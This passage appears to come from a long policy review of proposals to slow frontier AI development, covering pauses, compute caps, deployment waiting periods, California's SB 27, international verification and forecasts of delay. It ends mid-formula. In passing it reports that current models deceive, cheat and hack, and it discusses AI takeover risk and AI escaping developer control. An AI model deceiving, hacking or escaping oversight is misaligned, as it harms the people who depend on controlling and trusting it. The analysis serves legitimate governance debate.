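Belrose's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei used to make it too, but dropped it because current models deceive, cheat and hack in ways that researchers can study. Researchers could keep studying those models during a pause, but they would eventually learn most of what they could from them, and the objection would apply again. It is therefore stronger against a ten-year freeze than against a one-year pause, and weakest against pacing, which still allows new models.

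A harder problem is that safety and capabilities research overlap. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and much more useful. A ban broad enough to stop all capabilities research could therefore stop a lot of safety research, or force researchers to wait for official permission. Carlsmith would rather have developers earn approval for each new stage than have everyone stop once and hope to solve the problem before starting again.

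Others would accept a pause but want to delay it until AI can do much of the safety research itself. They also fear that stopping before the danger is obvious would use up public support. The subtitle of Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Erdil is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Waiting makes sense if somebody will recognise the right moment and still be able to stop, but Christiano now doubts that either condition will hold.

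### Christiano's change of position

In 2023 Christiano thought faster AI progress was probably harmful, but he explained publicly why he wasn't campaigning for a pause. He then put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to the description of Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano called for a pause. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. As Patel (2026) summarises the proposal in *Paul Christiano*, laboratories should stop algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mowshowitz describes a more demanding condition, that the pause last until alignment is ready as well.

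One reason is that he forecasts a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. He also thinks companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. According to Patel, he doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

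His point about security counts against the argument for saving a pause until later. If a company builds something extremely powerful and then tries to delay using it, somebody may steal it. The company would then be in a race with the thief and couldn't slow down even if it saw its own models behaving dangerously. A pause would be safest before anyone has built something so valuable to steal.

Christiano seems to have changed his mind mainly about when dangerous AI will arrive. In 2023 he considered the time just before dangerous AI to be the most valuable for safety work. If that time has now arrived, the same reasoning favours slowing down immediately. Mowshowitz similarly observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Anyone who thinks Christiano's one-in-three estimate is far too high has less reason to agree with him about the pause,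 although the laboratories' poor security is a problem on any timeline.

### Who would gain power?

Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants governments to require the whole industry to do the testing that Anthropic already does. A leading company that helps write the rules can make them cheap for itself to follow and expensive for its competitors.

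Karpf is especially doubtful about outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. He predicts that evaluators who sit in the same office and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for those jobs. He expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The METR evaluator who was offered a job at Anthropic declined it, but the offer shows that the temptation exists.

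These are objections to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf wants government enforcement, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, who used to run the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Amodei also supports some government enforcement in his November essay. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says governments should be able to block both the release and the internal training of dangerous models.

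Giving that power to governments creates a different danger, concentration of power, which is one of Carlsmith's central concerns about slowing down. He isn't very worried about regulation within one country, because a regulator can approve AI without building it, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft they don't make. But rival countries have no neutral authority above them. The United States would have to show its AI's workings to inspectors, some of whom might secretly work for China. Governments could avoid this by merging their projects, or one country could use overwhelming military force to impose limits on the rest, but either would put extraordinary power in very few hands.

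Enforcement could also threaten ordinary people's freedom. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Belrose thinks a world government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

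The longer a ban lasts, the more surveillance it needs. Governments can now watch a few chip manufacturers and very large data centres. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 top-end chips to train. If algorithms keep halving the computing power required every eight months, one chip will be enough in about nine years. At a third of that speed, it would take 27 years. Long before then, governments would have to watch small companies and individual researchers, so Hodak's warning is much more convincing for a ban lasting decades than for one lasting two or three years.

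Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, perhaps in the first company or government to build superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that a slowdown could give people time to prepare checks on that power. Whoever designs the limits could divide oversight between several bodies and make those bodies' powers expire unless countries renew them.

### Has restraint worked before?

Belrose presumes that people who want to hold back a technology must prove their case, because societies don't pause most new technologies. This is sensible, since the harms of a new invention are often easier to imagine than its benefits, and the people who would have benefited from a banned one never find out. wolajacy goes further and considers it worse to never build superintelligence than to accept even a moderate risk of extinction.

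Grace denies that societies develop everything valuable as fast as they can. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If people can neglect penicillin for a decade by accident, the economic pressure to build a technology must be weaker than it looks.

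Her examples of deliberate restraint include a 1974 agreement among biologists to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. They resumed the experiments under safety rules after a conference the following year. This shows that a pause can end on time, though the field was small and little money was at stake. Many countries also refuse to allow gene-edited babies, without needing a treaty. When a Chinese scientist created some anyway, China imprisoned him. Governments may therefore each restrain themselves if they all dislike the same thing.

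Nuclear weapons are a closer match for the military side of AI. Grace counts non-proliferation as an impressive success, since far fewer countries have the bomb than could build it. But Belrose points out that the major powers first raced to get it, and she expects AI to be more useful than any weapon. None of these precedents involved as much commercial value as AI does.

Caution can also last too long, as it did with the strep A vaccine trials. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that a very long stop is unlikely for AI, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Grace compares the fear of such a stop to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She is probably right that there would be far more pressure to restart AI than there was to test one vaccine. But a stop enforced by a powerful international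 body might still be hard to end, because that body could start to act to preserve itself.

### Which objections depend on the kind of slowdown?

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, feared that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one, covering some countries but not others, or large training runs but not chips and algorithms. Many of the objections are specifically to partial slowdowns like these. The table starts with the objections that depend most on a slowdown being unilateral, temporary or badly designed.

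| Objection | Does it need a unilateral slowdown? | Does it need a temporary one? | Does it need a badly designed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals get ahead | Almost entirely | No | Partly, since weak checks allow cheating |
| Overhang causes a jump | No | Yes, unless somebody breaks the limits | Mostly, since limits can cover chips and end gradually |
| Leading companies entrench themselves | No | No | Almost entirely |
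| Safety researchers run out of useful work | No | No, a longer stop is worse | Partly, since the rules can allow research on stronger models |
| The benefits never arrive | No, a global stop is worse | No, a permanent stop is worse | Partly |
| Governments gain too much power | No, a global limit is worse | No, a longer limit is worse | Partly |

Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Including China would remove most of the objection about rivals, but would require the kind of international authority that worries Carlsmith. Making the limits permanent would prevent a jump at the end, but would require more and more surveillance as algorithms improved. A global limit on computing power that lasted a few years would avoid the worst of both problems. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce one for about that long, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment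 research.

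## How could development be slowed, and for how long?

By November 2026, pacing had many supporters in Washington and San Francisco, but they hadn't agreed on what it would involve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless somebody works out how to define and enforce it. Several detailed proposals now exist, and they might delay development by anywhere from a few days to a year or more.

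| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one large training run by six weeks | Anthropic is doing this | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic has adopted this as an experiment | 2 weeks to a SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| Wait 60–90 days | Amodei wants a law requiring this | 2 months to a SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
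| Cap capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Proposal | About a year to an intelligence explosion |
| Combine a cap with a waiting period from April 2027 | Bill in California | "Quite optimistically", a year or so |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown and expects a SAR in 2027. Lifland describes the figures for waiting periods as medians of wide distributions. The figures are based on the assumption that a company applies the wait to every improvement in its models, however small.

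### Capping the computing power used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes towards making AI more capable. Outsiders can't enforce such a limit without knowing how the company uses its chips, so the plan starts with disclosure.

A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. It would convert time on different kinds of chip to a common unit, then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, partly by hand and partly with AI. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms, producing training data and running AI agents that help with any of these. Research that improves both safety and capabilities would also count as capabilities work. This makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety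 work, but it means the cap would restrict some useful safety research.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in a fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each disclosure also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company didn't count as capabilities work. They want false statements to carry legal liability, as they do in financial reports. They admit that the basic method wouldn't be reliable under a cap, which would give companies a reason to cheat, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

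Once the disclosures work, companies would move computing power out of capabilities research. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and safety and other research rises from 4% to 11%. The company would therefore have much more to sell while the cap lasted, which makes the policy less costly than switching the chips off.

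Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The feedback-loop equation gives a similar answer. Going from 66% to 15% cuts computing power for research by a factor of 4.4, and losing that much experimental compute would make software progress about half as fast. The cap would also cover the chips that run AI researchers, so the slowdown would be greater. If an intelligence explosion were nine months away at full speed, research at half speed would add nine months, and research at a third of the speed would add eighteen.

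The length of the delay also depends heavily on when the cap begins. If only three months of full-speed research remained at that point, working at half speed would add just three months. The cap would also weaken as companies bought more chips. If their computing power keeps tripling every year, in about 16 months 15% of it will equal 66% of what they have today.

Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

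An economic model gives some reason not to judge these policies by delay alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two places a company can find more computing power for safety research. Taking it from capabilities research delays more capable AI, while taking it from customers doesn't. When full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 51%. No rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by more than one further percentage point. But a 51% risk would still be a strong reason to want a long slowdown, and the model doesn't show what one would achieve, because it limits how long any capability can be delayed and how much service customers can lose.

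### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.

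Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. They would judge whether its safety practices are adequate and check that it follows them. Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but they could notice if a company broke a limit it had publicly accepted. They would be much less useful if, as Karpf fears, they became too close to the company.

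The speed limit is meant to stop AI from building its own successors without people intervening or understanding what is happening. Amodei's waiting period for new models would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have used it for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently.

During a 14-day wait to use a new model, researchers can carry on with the previous one, so they lose only the extra progress the new model would have made in that time. That loss grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is probably why the estimated delay to TED-AI is about twice the delay to a SAR. A computing cap, by contrast, slows research from its first day. Two members of the AI Futures Project, elifland and romeo, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better,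 and would ideally use both (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, LessWrong, 2026).

Amodei would rather block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This approach could allow faster progress when it is safe, but somebody has to decide whether the improvements are good enough. Lifland expects endless arguments over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. Measuring how a company uses its chips is easier, though auditors would still have to decide which research counts.

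### What Anthropic has already done

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The company says no incident prompted the delay. It has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

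The main benefit of the training delay may be better security. Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. If those repairs stop someone from stealing a powerful model, they could matter more than the two or three days of delay.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judges the 14-day wait far too short. Even if AI needed six more generations to escape Anthropic's control, six waits would add only 84 days. That figure is generous because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In Lifland's model, the delay is only about four weeks by the time of TED-AI.

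Häggström also criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait until competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei worries about what rivals would do with the time, though this is a stronger reason for refusing to stop altogether than for choosing 14 days. Lifland sees some value in the short wait as practice for a longer one.

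### A California bill

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed caps and waiting periods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could impose limits now with almost no preparation. It could begin with a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to run existing models for customers. It could then require them to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results are published. Alternatively, it could let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

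One proposed long-term ideal is a maximum level of risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors deciding whether companies stay below it. Such a limit would let companies go faster if they made their AI safer. But a 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year, and assessors would need to tell 1% from 3%, which no existing method can do.

In December, California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that would turn two of these ideas into law. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and impose a waiting period on their new models. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

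Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they found serious weaknesses in it (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a small new model can probably beat a much larger one from several months earlier, so companies might avoid the wait by using small models for research. They could also outsource research to start-ups that the bill doesn't cover. Independent checks on how companies divide their computing power wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

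The bill may also be too late. Kokotajlo's median date for a SAR is now May 2027, only a month after the limits would start, and even meeting that start date would be very fast for a legislature. On his timeline, the limits would slow hardly any human-led research, though the waiting period could still delay what came after the SAR. If a SAR is several years away, lawmakers have time to remove the loopholes, and the bill could do much more.

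### What an international agreement must verify

A slowdown in one country lasts only as long as its people are willing to let rivals catch up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. But that advantage is unlikely to allow the many years of slower development that Lifland wants, so he favours an international agreement.

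The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development, among other policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, known as Plan S, would go further. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence by limiting the size of training runs and banning research that leads to it, but people could keep using existing AI.

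In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says a developer can cheat on nearly any of these limits in two basic ways: it can mislead inspectors about what its known chips are doing, or use chips they don't know about. Even a rule about safety measures is open to both kinds of cheating, because a company could switch the measures off on hidden chips.

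| Proposal | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | Nobody uses the new model for AI research, either inside the company or through a customer who passes the results back |
| Computing cap | How much of the company's computing power goes to capabilities research, and that it has no hidden chips |
| Plan A | How each country uses its chips while AI development continues, and that none has a secret project |
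| Plan S | Where the chips are, that nobody is training a model above the limit, and that nobody is doing banned research |

Under Plan A, countries would have to let foreign inspectors distinguish permitted from forbidden research without learning valuable secrets. Plan S makes part of this easier, because inspectors need only distinguish running an old model from training a large new one. But its ban on research is harder to check than its limit on training, because a few people with a good idea for an algorithm may not need many chips.

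The technology for checking what chips are doing isn't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres. Inspectors and satellites could help confirm the shutdowns. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so countries would give up far less by signing. Verification is therefore worth working on even for people who don't want a treaty yet.

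### Where governments stand

No government has agreed to anything like this. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that relies on companies to police themselves. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", which means companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

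The accord supports Amodei's proposal for evaluators but doesn't limit the pace of development. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety.

Around the same time, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could let one country warn the other about a rogue system, but it wouldn't require either to slow down. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). In November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

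China has described pacing as a Cold War tactic. Amodei's version gives China some reason to be suspicious, because he combines safety cooperation with strict chip export controls. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also supports three bills intended to restrain Chinese AI. These measures might preserve the lead that makes a US slowdown possible, but they make it harder to persuade China that the slowdown is about safety.

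With so little support from the White House, state laws matter more. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum standard that states can exceed, and opposes a broad ban on state regulation. Such a ban could stop a bill like SB 27 before anyone found out whether it worked.

### How much delay do forecasters expect?

The investment firm Macroscopic Ventures commissioned forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate how long deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI. Oscar published the results on 8 December in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The forecasters gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more, counting both voluntary slowdowns and those required by governments.

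Short delays are much more likely than long ones, and some forecasters thought existing voluntary measures might already have caused a month's delay. Forecasters disagreed more about what governments would do. Four put the chance of US government action causing at least a month's delay at 25–30%, and another four at 55–70%.

The forecasters disagreed most about whether a slowdown would last. If pacing delays TED-AI by one year, their individual estimates of the chance that the delay will reach two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Combined with the overall 19% chance of a one-year delay, those estimates imply a 3–15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too. The forecasters thought states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a long delay. They also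 thought industry-wide coordination might require government action, which would be more likely after an AI-caused catastrophe.

Oscar then combined these forecasts with the AI Futures Project's timelines, which assume no more pacing than in the recent past. For each of the project's forecasters, Oscar took a distribution of dates for TED-AI and added delays drawn from the Swift Centre's forecast. This made the median dates 7 to 9 months later.

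The median dates moved by much more than the median delay, which was only about four months. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose TED-AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months, with a median of 12 months. Pacing has an 80% chance of delaying it by 4 months and a 20% chance of delaying it by 24. The median delay is 4 months, but the average is 8, as in the Swift Centre's forecast.

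With the longer delay, TED-AI can't arrive within 24 months. Its overall chance of having arrived therefore reaches 50% only once it has arrived in 62.5% of the cases with the shorter delay. That takes 15 months of the original 24, plus the 4-month delay, so the median comes 7 months later, at 19 months instead of 12.

The most questionable assumption is that pacing is equally likely on every timeline. Oscar thinks it is more likely on slower ones, because governments would have more time to pass laws, although faster progress might frighten them into acting. The forecasters with the shortest timelines also tended to give government action the lowest chance. In the example, if the long delays happened only when TED-AI was already more than a year away, the median would move by just 4 months, while dates that were already late would become much later.

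Some delay may also be counted twice, though this would make only a small difference. The timelines already include the recent amount of pacing, and some forecasters included a month of delay that may already have happened.

Changing the starting timeline makes a much larger difference. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judging the value of research, which is hard to measure. Without pacing, this version predicts TED-AI in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if that judgement improves as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes. An eight-month delay would move the later date to October 2029, still just inside the three-year window. But governments would have more than two years to act before then, so a delay past December 2029 would be more likely than on the AI Futures Project's timeline.

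## Does the case for slowing down depend on when transformative AI will arrive?

If transformative AI is further away, governments will have more time to slow it down but may have less reason to. A slowdown is worthwhile if the extra time reduces risk enough to outweigh the downsides of delay. The arrival date matters only because it affects how much the delay would reduce risk, how large the downsides would be, and whether anyone could slow development.

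Some arguments for restraint would apply even if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2045. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), Ord points out that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He thinks that people who impose huge risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

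### Four positions

People hold all four combinations of views about the date and about slowing down.

| | Wants slower progress | Doesn't want slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects very powerful AI within three years** | AI Futures Project, December 2026: pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown | Dario Amodei, January 2026: build it carefully, but don't hold back while others go ahead |
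| **Expects it later** | Toby Ord, July 2026: median of 2038, but wants a moratorium on superintelligence | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: transformation will take decades, so make society more resilient instead |

These forecasts are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project forecasts when TED-AI will arrive, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast economic and social effects. Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress.

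Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. Ord and Erdil expect very powerful AI at about that time even without a slowdown, so if they are right, most of that delay may happen anyway. The world might not use the time as well, though, because companies would spend those years racing.

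Amodei has since changed his position. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which Mowshowitz read as a commitment to racing, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible people worried about AI had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". By September he wanted AI development to slow down. He expected powerful AI soon both before and after this change, so a short timeline can't explain it. Christiano, by contrast, seems to have changed his mind mainly because dangerous AI looked much closer.

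More recently, Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, has also doubted the value of a pause.

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas society would have to find a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. He doesn't yet know what the moratorium should restrict. It could cap AI capabilities, how much they improve each year, or the computing power that AI may use for AI research.

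Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. Their forecast supports this view, because slow adoption already acts as a brake if organisations take decades to absorb a technology.

"Long" AI timelines are also shorter than they used to be, as former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought human-level AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought preparing was premature. Many sceptics now expect it in 10 or 20 years, so by the old argument they should want to start preparing too.

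This argument doesn't apply to everyone, since the median date among the LEAP experts is 2050. It also supports preparing rather than slowing down, because governments can pay for safety research and better security without limiting anyone's progress.

### What more time would change

The case for slowing down is weaker if transformative AI arrives later, because safety research continues in the meantime. In the earlier model of delay, if safety work cuts the risk by 22% a year, people should wait about nine years before launching superintelligence. If nobody could build it for twelve years anyway, any further delay would do more harm than good. But if safety work cuts the risk by only 5% a year, the best wait is almost sixteen years, so people should still delay nearly four years beyond those twelve. This assumes that work on today's models will still be useful for very different systems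 a decade later, which is far from certain.

Early limits could also delay more of AI's benefits. A one-year slowdown would delay superintelligence by at most a year whether it happened in 2027 or 2037, but the 2027 slowdown could also delay every useful AI product released in the decade between.

The rules might not suit the technology by then either. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote it. By 2035, different companies could be leading, and China could have a strong chip industry after 13 years of working around export controls. SB 27 exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, by 2038 a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with about 260,000 times less computing power. Progress that fast is unlikely to last so long, but even at a third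 of that rate the factor would be 64.

On the other hand, more time could make a slowdown much easier to achieve. Ord thinks people who dismiss an agreement between the United States and China assume the danger will remain abstract. If progress is gradual, leaders will eventually be able to see the danger in the systems they already have, and fear for their own families and countries may persuade them more than theory. Mass unemployment could also make slowing AI popular with voters.

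Negotiators would also have longer to work out verification. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. Ord recounts how somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries might similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. Ord says many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it.

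A later arrival date could even make waiting less harmful. Bostrom considers superintelligence urgent mainly because people are dying, and he thinks effective anti-ageing treatments are more likely to come first if superintelligence is decades away. If people became confident that such treatments would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years.

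More time doesn't make every kind of slowdown easier. The US lead over China could disappear by 2035, for example. A treaty would then be more necessary, and it might have to include countries and companies that don't yet matter.

How gradually AI arrives may matter more than when. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, but he worries that it could compress five years of progress into one. People learned to regulate cars and guns by living with weaker versions whose harms were manageable. If AI advanced that quickly, they might not get the same chance, whether in 2027 or 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures relies heavily on change being gradual, so much of it would fail if they were right about the date but wrong about the pace.

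### Now, or near dangerous capability levels?

Many people who want to slow AI down would rather do it when dangerous systems are close. *Slowing AI crunch time*, a short post on LessWrong, lists reasons to think an extra month is worth more at that point than years earlier. Researchers can use stronger models in their work and have a better idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Governments are more likely to be paying attention. Companies can also spend the time making the dangerous model itself safe, which they can't do before it exists.

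Amodei wants to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", while Bostrom would save most of the delay for even later, after the critical system exists. He thinks a small change in the length of that pause probably matters more than an equally small change in when the system arrives, and he expects the pause to be easier to control. The arrival date depends largely on technical difficulty and competition for investment, while a few company leaders or policymakers may be able to choose how long to hold back a finished system.

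Waiting for the best moment to slow down is risky, however, because slowing down may not be possible by then. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of delay when AI is close to dangerous levels of capability is worth three months of delay now, but has only a 60% chance of happening. The later month is then worth 1.8 months on average, compared with 1 for a guaranteed month now. Waiting is better if only one delay is possible, but doing both would be worth 2.8 months.

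The case for slowing down now therefore depends mainly on whether it would make a later slowdown harder. If an early slowdown cut the chance of a later one from 60% to 20%, trying both would be worth only 1.6, and waiting would be better. If it served as practice and raised the chance to 80%, trying both would be worth 3.4.

Bostrom gives reasons to fear the first outcome. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Campaigns that governments ignored could also do damage, because the people who had warned of a catastrophe would lose credibility if none followed. Both dangers are greater if transformative AI is a long way off.

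*Slowing AI crunch time* predicts that policies to slow AI now would mostly make similar policies more likely later. The main exception is that a leading company can use its lead over rivals to slow down only once. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 calculations would let smaller developers catch up, leaving the leaders less room to slow down later. Making computing power more expensive would preserve the lead, because it would slow everyone by roughly the same amount. On this account, early slowing does little harm if it affects all developers equally.

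Even people who would rather wait to slow AI development need the tools for doing so to exist first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the industry. It asks the US government only to support an international effort to develop them, so that slowing down is an option. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the statement, wants people to build the tools "before we need them".

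In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues against a complete pause because nobody knows when the critical period will begin, so nobody can time the pause precisely. Stopping too early would hold AI at a stage where safety work achieves less, and people would learn nothing more about when the critical period was coming. Brakes that governments can apply lightly at first and harder as the danger grows would be better.

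Another answer is to tie the rules to what AI can do rather than to a date. IFP, a think tank, proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into serving customers, developing new applications, or making further automation safer. If AI research stalled for ten years, companies would not reach the thresholds and would lose very little.

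A summary of the proposal in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds a political reason to prepare early. If governments have no plan when AI starts causing serious disruption, a public backlash could push them into badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

This is a good way to make policy less dependent on forecasts, but someone still has to determine when a company crosses the threshold. Companies have a strong incentive to argue that they haven't. There may also be little time to agree on the thresholds, since Anthropic is already close to its own.

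### Planning without knowing the date

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. He illustrates the consequences with Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. Under that forecast, a government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of being unprepared.

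Because the arrival date of transformative AI is so uncertain, politicians need to plan for a range of dates, not just the one that suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor whose experts disagree about whether the local volcano will erupt within a year or in more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan, because there may be no time for anything else, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. For AI, the evacuation plan might be a legal power to halt training within days, and the earthworks might be a treaty with reliable inspections.

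A treaty could still be worth starting even if it might come too late. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. Some projects also become much more valuable with time. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If a slow project could do ten times as much good as a quick one, even a 50% chance of being too late wouldn't be a good reason to abandon it.

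People who focus on short timelines can make a strong reply that their work has more leverage. Fewer people are preparing for AI that arrives very soon, and society would be least ready for it. Those who are preparing know which companies, models and politicians they have to deal with. They also have more risk to remove. Ord accepts several of these advantages, and thinks governments in particular pay far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early.

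How much leverage they need depends on the forecast. Suppose effort aimed at an early arrival is useful only if AI comes early, and effort aimed at a late arrival only if it comes late:

```
leverage needed = (1 − p) ÷ p
```

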